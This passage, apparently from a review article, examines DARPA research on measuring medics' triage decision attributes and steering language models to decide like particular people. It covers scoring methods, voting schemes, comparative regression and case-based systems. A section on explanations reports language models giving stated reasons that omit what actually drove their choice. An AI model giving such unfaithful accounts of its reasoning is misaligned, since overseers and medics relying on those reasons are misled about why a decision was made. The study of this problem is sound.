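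Experienced staff can be more consistent. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, ten Saudi triage nurses agreed closely with their own earlier answers, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). Agreement between senior and junior nurses was lower, at 0.63, or 0.77 when near misses counted as partial agreement. The gap suggests that some differences between people persist. These could be differences in skill, though, because a nurse who always overlooks the same warning sign would also give consistent answers.

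Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate skill from preference when there is an agreed standard for the facts. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, applied it to 168 American emergency physicians, who read 30 cases and decided what to do with each patient, including whether to transfer them to a specialist trauma centre. The method uses two numbers:

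- Sensitivity = ln(severe cases transferred / severe cases kept) − ln(minor cases transferred / minor cases kept)
- Threshold = −ln(minor cases transferred / minor cases kept)

Two imaginary doctors show the difference.

| | Severe cases transferred | Minor cases transferred | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90% | 50% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Doctor B | 50% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Suppose two doctors are equally good at telling severe injuries from minor ones, but Doctor A accepts many needless transfers to avoid missing a severe case and Doctor B does not. The real physicians varied in both diagnostic skill and willingness to accept needless transfers, so much of what looks like a difference in values in triage data may be a difference in skill.

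Even a physician's threshold for transferring patients depends partly on where they work. Physicians whose hospitals had no ties to a trauma centre were more reluctant to transfer patients, perhaps because a transfer was harder to arrange. An algorithm that copied one of them would show the same reluctance at hospitals where transfers were easier to arrange.

### Finding the attributes

Researchers on DARPA's programme looked for attributes in several ways. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier psychological research and interviews with triage experts, and settled on protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with current patients), moral desert and utilitarianism. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) combined written dilemmas with psychometric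 tests (standardised questionnaires for traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules). They tried several other attributes before concentrating on lives saved (their "volume of life") and quality of life. The evaluation team later used four more attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | Defined by |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | How far a medic gives priority to maximising the number of survivors | Cohn and colleagues |
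| Quality of life | How far a medic favours patients likely to function well afterwards | Cohn and colleagues |
| Merit focus | How far priority depends on a patient's moral responsibility for the situation | McVay and colleagues |
| Affiliation focus | How far priority depends on a patient's closeness to the medic's own unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | How far medics put their own safety first when triage is dangerous | McVay and colleagues |
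| Search or stay | How far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | McVay and colleagues |

Measuring merit or affiliation focus does not imply that medics may lawfully act on it.

DARPA told bidders in 2025 that no canonical set of attributes exists, so it is reasonable for the list to change. It wants research to find attributes that generalise and predict trust. But the attributes that best predict whether Harris trusts an algorithm may not be those that matter most to his patients. Researchers who test twenty attributes on one group of medics may also find two that predict trust only by chance, so they need to test those two on a second group.

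The low end of a scale can also be ambiguous. Cohn and colleagues say that someone who scores low on the quality-of-life scale may give priority to patients with severe impairments. Harris instead ignores patients' later health altogether, so a scale that runs from "favours good recovery" to "favours poor recovery" ought to place him in the middle.

### Scoring one answer

A decision probe is a question within a scenario, written so that the answer reveals an attribute of the person answering. In one of Cohn and colleagues' ten probes for the attribute "lives saved", a screen shows two casualties and the medic picks one of five courses of action. Medics who favour the casualty more likely to survive score high, and those who favour the more critical one score low.

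Choosing between the sergeant and the driver would make a poor probe, because a medic could choose the sergeant for quality of life or out of loyalty to the unit. To test only for lives saved, a researcher could put both men in the same unit and give them the same chance of full recovery, so that they differ only in their odds of survival. Treating the driver would then score 1 and treating the sergeant 0.

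Somebody still has to decide what each answer means. In Hu and colleagues' set of 62 scenarios, the researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The labels serve as an answer key for what each choice reveals about the medic, rather than for which patient the medic should treat, and they can be wrong.

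Suppose the driver is replaced by a man who has a 95% chance of survival with the supplies and a 90% chance without them. He is by far the more survivable casualty, but the supplies would raise his chances by only 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for the sergeant. Harris, who wants to save as many lives as possible, would treat the sergeant. A key that equates "more survivable" with "saves more lives" would give Harris a low score for following his own principle. Cohn and colleagues later added injury severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer to medics, but severity alone does not show how much difference treatment would make.

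### From answers to a profile

Cohn and colleagues compared targets that averaged a medic's scores into a single number with targets that described the whole spread of the medic's answers. With single-number targets, alignment scores typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even when the researchers had designed an algorithm's decisions to be an ideal match for the target.

A simple scoring rule can rank an algorithm that exaggerates a medic's main tendency above one that copies the medic perfectly. Suppose a medic's answers score 1 in 70% of probes and 0 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.7. For each answer, an algorithm earns 1 minus the distance between that answer and the medic's average, so an answer of 1 earns 0.7 and an answer of 0 earns 0.3. A perfect copy of the medic averages (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58, while an algorithm that always answers 1 averages 0.7. If the medic's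 answers split evenly between 1 and 0, any mix of 1s and 0s averages 0.5.

Cohn and colleagues therefore switched to kernel density estimation, which turns a few answers into a smooth curve. The method places a bell-shaped bump over each answer, adds the bumps together and scales the result so that the area under it is 1. The curve is high where a person's answers cluster and low where they are sparse.

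If five answers score 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, their average of 0.68 does not show that one answer was very different from the others. The curve can show this, but only if the bumps are narrow enough.

| Width of each bump (standard deviation) | Height of curve at 0.2 | Height at 0.5 | Height at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 2.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 1.07 |

With narrow bumps, this medic has a strong tendency towards high scores and a separate, weaker tendency towards low ones. With wide bumps, the dip in the middle disappears, and the medic seems to have one broad tendency. Both rows use the same answers, but there are so few that the profile depends partly on the width someone chooses.

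### Comparing two profiles

Cohn and colleagues compare a person's distribution with an algorithm's using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. Suppose a person treats the more survivable casualty in 70% of cases and the more critical one in 30%, while an algorithm treats the more survivable one in 40% and the more critical one in 60%. The average is then 55% for the more survivable casualty and 45% for the more critical one.

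1. Average the two distributions: (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 and (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45.
2. Measure the person's distance from the average: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45) = 0.068.
3. Measure the algorithm's distance from it: 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.45) = 0.065.
4. Average the two distances: about 0.067.

The logarithms are to base 2, so the result is in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

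If the alignment score were 1 minus the divergence, this algorithm's divergence of 0.067 would give it a score of 0.93, even though it usually treats the more critical casualty and the person usually treats the other one. Some researchers use the square root of the divergence instead, which would give a score of 0.74. An alignment score of 0.9 therefore means little without the formula and the scores that a baseline algorithm or a random stranger would get.

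Divergence also doesn't depend on which answers belong to which cases. Suppose Harris treats the more survivable casualty in the first seven of ten cases and an algorithm does so in the last seven. Both have a 70/30 distribution, so the divergence is zero, but they agree on only four cases. A test of whether an algorithm decides as Harris does should also count how often they make the same choice in the same case.

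### Calibrating against other people

Cohn and colleagues later replaced the experts' fixed scores with a comparison against a reference population. The people in it answered both simplified trade-off questions and the more realistic scenarios. For each probe, the researchers then estimated how likely people with a given level of an attribute were to make each choice. They inferred a new person's profile by comparing that person's choices with those estimates.

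Suppose that in one probe 90% of people who care strongly about lives saved treat the more survivable casualty, but so do 60% of people who care little about it. In another probe the figures are 80% and 20%. If the two answers are independent within each group, the probability of treating the more survivable casualty both times is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for people who care strongly and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for people who care little. That pair of answers is six times as likely from someone who cares strongly, and most of that evidence comes from the second probe. A fixed key that gave both answers the same score would not reflect the difference in evidence between the probes.

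This is an improvement because the meaning of an answer no longer depends entirely on how the scenario's author interpreted it, but it makes the choice of reference population important. If civilians treat the more critical casualty because they do not understand the injuries, a medic's deliberate choice of that casualty could look like the same tendency.

When Cohn and colleagues rescored their last experiment this way, alignment on quality of life predicted trust, which it had not done reliably with the old scores. They developed the method because the old scores performed badly in that experiment, so only new data can show how much of the improvement is repeatable.

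### How many answers a profile needs

The early evidence that people have distinct decision styles comes from a study of ten people. Cohn and colleagues report that participants "naturally clustered" by their willingness to deny care, their concern for quality of life and the priority they gave to the mission. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods describe what appears to be the same study in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, and the additional details they give make the evidence much less convincing.

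The ten participants were two physicians, a nurse, a paramedic, an emergency medical technician and five people with no medical training. Nine completed three scenarios and the nurse completed one, for a total of 28 treatment plans. In one scenario, a roadside bomb has injured six people, including an intelligence officer whose safe return is the purpose of the mission. The officer has an eye injury, while another man is deteriorating rapidly after losing part of a leg. Treating the officer first would suggest that the participant gives the mission high priority.

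One author read the plans and scored each from 1 to 10 on five attributes. No second rater checked the scores, although Cohn and colleagues describe the scoring as the work of subject matter experts. The figures that Phillips and colleagues published are synthetic approximations of the real data. They also did not analyse how much each person's scores varied between scenarios. That analysis would be needed before calling a cluster a personal style.

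Medical knowledge is another possible explanation for the clusters. People with medical training averaged 5.6 for willingness to deny care, compared with 3.4 for people without it. Some of that difference may reflect knowledge of which patients treatment could help, and DARPA's definition of an attribute excludes competence. Phillips and colleagues say their findings are very unlikely to generalise and present the work as a test of ways to display such data.

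Later studies had more participants but few answers from each. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. Their trial run used about 12 per attribute, which they judged too few, and the next experiment used six. For comparison, Mohan and colleagues estimated that it would take 100 or more decisions to estimate one physician's sensitivity and threshold directly.

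With only six probes, chance can greatly affect the result. A medic who would treat the more survivable casualty 70% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of doing so in three or fewer of six probes, and would then look either undecided or inclined the other way. With 40 probes, the chance of doing so in half or fewer is below 1%. If the same medic treats the more survivable casualty in five of six probes one week and three of six the next, the divergence between the two weeks is 0.09, which is larger than the divergence between the person and the algorithm in the worked example.

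Kernel density estimation smooths the answers a medic gave, but it cannot show how the medic would have answered the other thirty questions. Calibration helps more because it uses information from other people, but the fewer answers a medic gives, the more the profile describes those people rather than the medic.

### Whether the attributes are stable

Cohn and colleagues describe attributes as stable traits that people express differently in different situations. In their example, a medic with a strong preference for saving lives first treats the casualties with the best chance of survival, then turns to more critical patients once enough lives are saved. They argue that the medic's underlying attribute stays the same throughout.

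This is plausible, since any sensible principle, including Harris's, recommends different actions in different circumstances. But if researchers can attribute every change in behaviour to context, no behaviour could show that the attribute had changed or had never existed. They can test the claim only if they say in advance when a person's behaviour will change.

This is easy for Harris, who should treat whichever casualty gains the most from the supplies. Repeatedly choosing otherwise counts against describing him as someone who maximises lives. Cohn and colleagues' own example would arguably fail this test. Someone who maximises lives never decides that enough have been saved, so a medic who changes course for that reason must also care about something else, such as giving the worst-off a chance.

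Retesting provides another check. If Harris scores higher than Novak on lives saved in March, he should usually do so again in May, on new cases as well as repeated ones. If their order reversed about as often as it held, neither score would be worth copying. The Ghanaian and Saudi studies repeated their questions, but those questions were about how urgent a case was. A person could judge urgency very consistently and still be inconsistent about whether a thief should wait.

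The programme's most direct check tested whether answers given at a desk predict behaviour in a freer setting. McVay and colleagues measured participants' attributes and then had them carry out triage in an open virtual world, where they could move around and act without choosing from a short menu. They report that the measured attributes predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and the triage tags that participants assigned, along with effects of proximity and of a threat introduced during the exercise. This is the right kind of test because no one labels the options for the medic. However, they do not report how large the effects were, so the attributes could be anything from strong to weak predictors. Medics may also behave differently when casualties are real and can die.

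An independent study suggests that this last step is a serious obstacle. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency physicians' decisions in a simulation with hospital records of injured patients they had treated. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, skill at recognising severe injuries carried over moderately well from the simulation to practice, with a correlation of 0.46. The threshold for transferring patients did not carry over, with a correlation of 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51) across all 38 physicians with records.

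The physicians were consistent within the simulation, with reliability scores of 0.80 and 0.86 for the two types of case, but they behaved differently at work. In the simulation they transferred 37% of patients with minor injuries. In practice, the median physician saw 579 such patients a year, and the median number of transfers was 15. Ordering a transfer in the simulation took little effort and did not require another hospital to find a bed.

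The sample was small, and a correlation as high as 0.5 would still fit the data. Mohan and colleagues also suspect that simplifying the simulation distorted the measurement. A transfer threshold is a preference about which mistakes to risk when the facts are uncertain. The physicians' answers in the simulation were consistent, but they did not reliably reveal what the physicians preferred with real patients. Merit focus and affiliation focus differ from a transfer threshold and may well be more stable.

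## Computer tests of algorithms set to decide like a particular person

Once researchers have measured how much Harris cares about saving lives, they need a program that uses the measurement to choose between the sergeant and the driver. They can describe the attribute to a language model and have it choose, have the model rate the options and calculate the choice from those ratings, or look up how people with similar profiles decided similar cases. To test such a program, they give it written scenarios and count how often it picks the option that fits the profile.

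### Instructing a language model

Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for each of their six attributes, one for each end of the scale. Someone high in protocol focus, for example, sticks to the rules even when this wastes time or makes people unhappy, while someone low in it makes exceptions. The model, which had no training on triage decisions, received one set of instructions, a scenario and the possible answers, and had to write out its reasoning before choosing.

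Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Hu and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times, five with instructions for the level they wanted and five with the opposite instructions. They counted each answer as a vote for the option chosen, or against it if the instructions were the opposite ones. They call this weighted self-consistency.

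Suppose the target is high utilitarianism, which favours the driver, but the model tends to choose the sergeant.

| | Driver | Sergeant |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for (high instructions) | 2 | 3 |
| Votes against (low instructions) | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | −2 |

The driver wins, although most of the answers to the high instructions chose the sergeant. The votes against cancel out the model's habit and leave only the difference that the instructions made. The benefit of voting also comes from the votes against. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, did no better with five votes for and none against than with a single answer.

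However, the method does not use the size of that difference. A split of 3–2 under one set of instructions and 2–3 under the other produces the same choice as 5–0 and 0–5. With two options, unless there is a tie, the same ten answers give opposite choices for the high and low targets, so the method has no setting for a medic who falls between them. If both sets of instructions produce the same split, every option scores zero, including treating the man with the broken finger, which appeared in none of the answers.

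Hu and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines its accuracy for high targets with its accuracy for low ones:

F1 = 2 × high × low / (high + low)

| Model | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

The first column makes the baseline algorithms look worse than they are. A baseline is not told the target, so it gives the same answers for high and low targets. If each scenario has one high and one low option, its accuracies on the two targets add up to 100%. A model that picks the high option 80% of the time therefore gets an F1 of 2 × 80 × 20 / 100 = 32, and no baseline can get above 50. The comparison between the other two columns is more informative, and so is the failure of Falcon, which the instructions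 hardly affected.

These models are now obsolete, and the results matter mainly because they showed in 2024 that a language model could take on an attribute without retraining. The results for single attributes are shaky. Hu and colleagues describe utilitarianism and risk aversion as the hardest to steer, but in their appendix the hardest is fairness. Of the 62 scenarios, 21 tested utilitarianism, eight risk aversion, six fairness and only three protocol focus, so one changed answer moves the accuracy for protocol focus by 33 percentage points.

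To get a perfect score, a model must follow instructions to be unfair as well as fair, including instructions to favour friends and people of high status. The score therefore measures whether people can steer the model, and a model with a perfect score may still make choices that nobody should make. The score also does not measure medical competence, because the scenarios offer several plausible answers and a program can pick the one that sounds fair without understanding the injuries.

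*ALIGN* tested newer models on the same scenarios, using instructions but no voting. A baseline would average about 50%. With instructions, Mistral 7B averaged 75.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 65.7%, Qwen2.5 32B 75.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 74.1%, so the largest model did no better than Mistral, which is a tenth of its size. Kaleido-XXL, a model that rates whether an option supports or opposes a given value, reached 82.6%, but only 50% on fairness.

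### What models choose by default

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DecisionFlow* that the original 62 scenarios contained frequent alignment errors. They revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200, which people then checked. Scores on the original set, including those in *ALIGN*, were therefore calculated using a partly faulty answer key.

On the revised set, models without instructions strongly favoured the high end of the scales. Qwen2.5 7B chose the high option 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 14B 82% and GPT-4o 85.5%. Instructions were often not enough to overcome this. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to decide like someone at the low end, it picked the matching option in only 22% of cases.

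Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, found a similar tendency on other kinds of question and attributed it to how developers train the models. This is plausible because developers presumably encourage fairness, following rules and saving the most people, which are all at the high end of these scales. This tendency means that an algorithm may copy some medics much better than others. For example, it could be poor at copying a medic who breaks protocol whenever it seems pointless, but good, with almost no adjustment, at copying one who follows it.

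Models' default choices can also be unstable. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) gave three models 200 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should see a doctor first. Each model answered all 200 three times. GPT-4o's agreement with its own earlier answers had an average kappa of −0.14, slightly worse than chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.09.

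Kohane did not even reword the questions. If a model's choice changes when the question stays the same, it is hard to say that the model has a default priority, and a test of rewording would first have to separate the effect of the new words from this random variation. Kohane used 2024 models through their public chat pages. Current models may be more consistent, but it would take more than one run of a newer model to show that.

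### Leaving the choice to arithmetic

One way to reduce the effect of a model's tendencies is to have it rate the options instead of choosing one, as Kitware does with comparative regression.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, gives an example about favouring one's own side. Patient A is a soldier in the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries, and patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The model receives a definition of the attribute and some similar cases with their ratings, then rates both options from 0 to 100. It rates treating A at 100 and treating B at 0. If the target is 90, A is 10 points away and B is 90 points away, so the program selects treating A.

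With more than one attribute, the program measures the straight-line distance between an option's ratings and the person's targets. For two attributes, with ratings *r* and targets *t* on a scale from 0 to 1:

distance = √((*r*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*r*₂ − *t*₂)²)

Suppose Novak's target is 0.9 for quality of life and 0.5 for favouring the unit. The model rates treating the sergeant at 0.9 for quality of life and 1.0 for favouring the unit, and treating the driver at 0.2 and 0.0.

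- Sergeant: √(0² + 0.5²) = 0.50
- Driver: √(0.7² + 0.5²) = 0.86

The sergeant is nearer, so the program treats him.

This method is easier to inspect than a choice by the model. Novak can read the ratings, repeat the calculation and see whether a surprising choice came from a bad rating or a bad target. The program can also reuse the ratings for Harris by changing the targets, without running the model again. In tests by Adams and colleagues, this method was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones, whereas a model following instructions did poorly on the low ones.

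The arithmetic also has no way to ignore an attribute. Suppose Novak refuses to favour the unit, and the researchers set that target to 0. The sergeant's distance rises to 1.0 and the driver's falls to 0.7, so the program treats the driver. The sergeant's membership of the unit now counts against him, when Novak wanted to ignore it. Similarly, with the soldier and the enemy, a target of 10 would make the program treat the enemy first even if the soldier's injuries were far more urgent, because the injuries do not enter the calculation. A medic who ignored affiliation would look at the injuries. To copy that medic, the program needs a separate weight for each attribute, so that it can give affiliation no weight. Adams and colleagues list such weights as future work.

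The triage researchers score the result by comparing the average attribute value of the chosen options with the target:

Alignment score = 1 − |average value of choices − target|

If the target is 0.9 and the choices average 0.7, the score is 0.8. The difference between them must be absolute, or a program that undershot the target would score above 1. Adams and colleagues report an average improvement of 31% over the baseline algorithm, with better scores on most targets. Because the score is based on averages, it can hide differences in individual decisions.

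DecisionFlow also uses calculation, but it starts from the details of the case:

1. The language model lists the features of each option that might matter, such as how badly each patient is hurt.
2. It gives each feature a weight that reflects the target attribute, and drops features whose weight is below a cut-off.
3. It builds a formula that adds up the weighted features of each option.
4. It chooses the option with the highest total and writes an explanation.

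If the target is high fairness, a patient's rank should drop out at the second step while the injuries stay in. This avoids treating a patient's rank as a point against him. For GPT-4o on the 200 triage scenarios, Chen and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| Majority of three answers | 89.0% | 49.5% | 69.25% |
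| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.25% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on low targets, where the model's default tendencies hurt its results most. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 30%, but gains of that size over the best alternative came from problems about choosing crops and shares. On triage, the gain ranged from 0.4 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B to 16 with GPT-4. Three people who checked 80 cases step by step found the second step the least reliable, because the model sometimes gave features the wrong weight or left out important ones.

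### Looking up earlier decisions

Case-based reasoning starts from a library of earlier decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues) describes such a system, which another team on DARPA's programme designed for triage. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in enough detail to follow.

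The system first builds the library. For each past decision, it stores the situation, the choice, the attribute value that the choice expressed and an analysis of what might happen next. It produces this analysis by simulating many possible futures, estimating unknown facts from similar events and applying rules of thumb. It then learns which features matter most when it judges whether two cases are alike.

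When a new case arrives, the system retrieves the most similar stored decisions for each possible choice. Suppose it finds three for treating the driver, with "lives saved" values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and weights them by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimate for treating the driver is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.77. If the same calculation gives 0.31 for treating the sergeant, and Harris's target is 0.8, the system chooses to treat the driver.

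The last step is the same as in comparative regression, but the ratings come from stored cases rather than from a language model's reading of the scenario. The results therefore depend heavily on which cases are stored. If none is a mass-casualty event, even the closest match to such an event may be very different from it.

In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues applied the case-based method to triage, and according to Mainali and colleagues it improved alignment in simulated scenarios. Mainali and colleagues then compared the method with GPT-4 and GPT-5, both using weighted self-consistency, on choices between health insurance plans. They invented three customers, one who avoids risk, one who tolerates it and one in between, and tested each program on 1,000 questions per customer. The case-based system and GPT-4 both matched the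 answer key 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 matched it 89.5%, a difference of about nine answers in 3,000.

The totals don't show that the language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers but did worse for the moderate one, for whom the case-based system did better. Mainali and colleagues suspect that it is hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. The voting may have contributed too. For the moderate customer, votes from the instructions for both extremes counted against a plan, so a plan that suited the moderate customer would have lost votes if it also suited the cautious one.

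The comparison does not show which method copies people better, because the case-based system had 5,000 training examples and the language models had none. In addition, the answer key came from a neural network's estimates of how much risk each plan involved, rather than from real customers' choices.

### Copying a real clinician or a protocol

Kohane tried to align three language models with an actual clinician, himself. He gave them 100 of his triage decisions as examples and asked them to decide the 200 pairs again. GPT-4o's agreement with him, measured by kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced's fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05.

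To measure the effect of such attempts, Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (*C*after − *C*before) + λ(*P*after − *P*before)

*C* is the model's average agreement with the clinician, *P* is the average agreement between its own repeated runs, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Kohane set λ to 1. GPT-4o's self-agreement rose from −0.14 to 0.19, so its index was 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42. Claude's index was −0.37 and Gemini's was −0.34.

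Measuring consistency is useful, but adding it to agreement can give misleading results. When Kohane told the models to decide by the number of healthy years an appointment would save, GPT-4o gave identical answers in all three runs and got an index of 1.07, the highest in the study, even though its agreement with Kohane had fallen from 0.17 to 0.09. A model can therefore score very well on the index by consistently giving answers that agree poorly with the person's, so it would be better to report agreement and consistency separately.

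Kohane also tested whether the results depended on the choice of target. In an easier task with patients from groups with clearly different levels of illness, Claude had agreed with him perfectly. When he changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain went first, Claude's agreement dropped to 0.31, and examples did not raise it. GPT-4o's index on that task went from 0.31 to −0.48. A model that copies Harris's decisions well might therefore copy Novak's badly, even if the two medics differ on only one point.

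When an algorithm is tested against a single clinician, some of the disagreement between them may come from noise in the clinician's own answers. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions on a large scale, which would help to separate this noise from real disagreement.

An algorithm that copies a protocol is easier to check than one that copies a person, because the protocol gives an expected answer for each case. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues took 1,000 casualties from a synthetic set of more than 10,000 and simulated their condition for 15 minutes after injury. A language model read a description of each casualty and assigned one of four tags: immediate, delayed, minimal or expectant (unlikely to survive). The researchers compared its tags with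 those that three published protocols, START, SALT and BCD Sieve, would give.

Without a protocol in its instructions, the model assigned tags that matched none of the three protocols well and tended to understate how serious the injuries were. Including a protocol improved the match, and adding worked examples improved it further, most of all for START. For the other two, the examples also led the model to tag more delayed casualties as immediate. In a real emergency, that would send scarce treatment to people who could have waited.

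These tests can reveal mistakes in a way the attribute tests cannot. But an ordinary program produced the answer key by applying the protocols directly, so the language model is useful only when the information is a description in words that such a program cannot read.

### Setting several attributes at once

A real medic has a position on every attribute at once, which is harder to copy than an extreme position on one attribute. Adams and colleagues tested comparative regression on pairs of chatbot answers that differed on up to five qualities, such as correctness and length. Picking at random would be right half the time. With a 70-billion-parameter model, comparative regression was right 68.4% of the time and instructions alone 57.2%. On moral questions from an online forum, with up to six values in the target, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%. Both methods got worse as the number of attributes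 grew.

DARPA's evaluation team got more encouraging results. McVay and colleagues report that aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than baseline algorithms on all four attributes the team added. The aligned algorithms also did better on several artificial pairs of attributes, such as affiliation paired with merit, and on targets that combined all four attributes as measured in actual participants. The advantage held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and was larger than the variation between people's scores.

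The test with participants' own profiles comes closest to what DARPA wants, since most earlier targets were extreme or invented. It suggests that the approach does not depend on one model or on exaggerated instructions. However, a significant advantage over the baseline is easy to achieve, because the baseline has no information about the target. A harder test would compare the algorithm set to decide like Harris with one set to decide like another medic, or with a simple rule such as "treat whoever gains most".

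### Whether the written reasons explain the choice

Nearly all these programs give reasons for their choices. Hu and colleagues suggest showing users these reasons so they can judge how much to trust the system. This works only if the reasons are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the choice. A medic who reads "I treated the driver because more people will survive" will probably assume that a different estimate of survival would have led to a different choice.

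With weighted self-consistency, the displayed reason can omit what decided the vote. Hu and colleagues pick the reason at random from the answers that chose the winning option. In the vote between the driver and the sergeant, it would come from one of the two answers that chose the driver, so it could not mention the five votes against the sergeant. Without those five votes, the sergeant would have won 3–2.

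A program can also pick the expected option for a poor reason. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant can give six patients a moderate chance of survival each, or give three a high chance and three a low one. The answer key labels the second option risk-averse, which makes sense if risk means uncertainty about the number of survivors. If the chances are 50% in the first option and 80% and 20% in the second, both lead to three expected survivors, but the variance is 1.5 in the first and 0.96 in the second. Llama 2 13B, instructed to be risk-averse, chose the second option, but its stated reason was that treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate. The test counts this answer as correct, although the scenario does not say that the survival rate would fall.

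DecisionFlow is meant to prevent such gaps by deriving the choice and the explanation from the same calculation. But Chen and colleagues report an error in which the model calculated a total of 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then labelled the lower-scoring one optimal. A reader who checked the numbers would notice the contradiction, which would be harder to spot in plausible prose.

The reasons a model gives after making a choice are even weaker evidence. Kohane asked the models to justify their choices and gave them a list of ethical principles to draw on. Gemini had put a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease ahead of a 43-year-old with breast cancer, and its justification was that this favoured the worst-off, taken to be the older patient. GPT-4o and Claude cited the same principle for choosing the patient with cancer. Kohane acknowledges that the models might just be picking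 from the list consistently.

Hu and colleagues found that models generally did better when they wrote their reasoning before choosing, so the written reasons probably have some influence on the answer. But they did not test whether those reasons include everything that affected the choice, a problem they acknowledge by citing a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues on measuring faithfulness. A simple check would be to swap only the sergeant's and the driver's units. If the program then changed its choice but still gave only medical reasons, those reasons would not be faithful.

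In comparative regression, the distances fully explain how the ratings led to the choice, but the model's reasons for the ratings are open to the same doubt. A case-based system has an advantage here. Rauch and colleagues designed theirs to list the factors for and against a decision, with the weight of each, and it can also show the earlier cases it used. If the cases shown are the ones that entered the calculation, they are a record of how the decision was made rather than an explanation produced afterwards. A medic with thirty casualties would hardly have time to read such a record, but it could later help someone find out why the driver did not get the supplies.

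## Triage experiments on trust and delegation

Setting a program to treat the driver, as Harris would, serves DARPA's purpose only if Harris then trusts it more than a program that treats the sergeant. Researchers on In the Moment have tested this by showing triage decisions to medics, nurses, doctors and members of the public and asking how far they would trust whoever made them. In the first experiment, alignment had no detectable effect on trust. In later experiments, it had a small effect on trust ratings. The most quoted result comes from a test in which medics had to choose between two algorithms.

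### The shared design

The experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. A participant answers decision probes, and the researchers use the answers to estimate the participant's attributes.
2. The researchers select decision-makers to show this participant. One usually has attributes close to the participant's and another has very different ones. There may also be a baseline algorithm.
3. The participant reads what each decision-maker did in several scenarios, without learning which of them are AI.
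4. The participant rates how far they trust each decision-maker, and says which one they would delegate to or how willing they would be to delegate.
5. The researchers test whether trust and delegation rise with the alignment score.

Harris, for example, might see that decision-maker A treated the more survivable casualty in five of six scenarios and decision-maker B did so in one. Neither is labelled as software, so a general distrust of software, or a belief that it is always accurate, cannot affect Harris's comparison.

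*In the Moment*, DARPA's 2022 call for bids, set targets of 60% and 85% for how often people choose the aligned algorithm. DARPA based these targets on research into how well nurses perform at triage, so 85% is not a threshold at which delegation becomes common or safe. The call also set preliminary targets of 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2 for the correlation between the alignment score and people's ratings of trust. For measures of trust, DARPA described correlations between 0.25 and 0.4 as medium and higher ones as strong.

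### A null result and a second attempt

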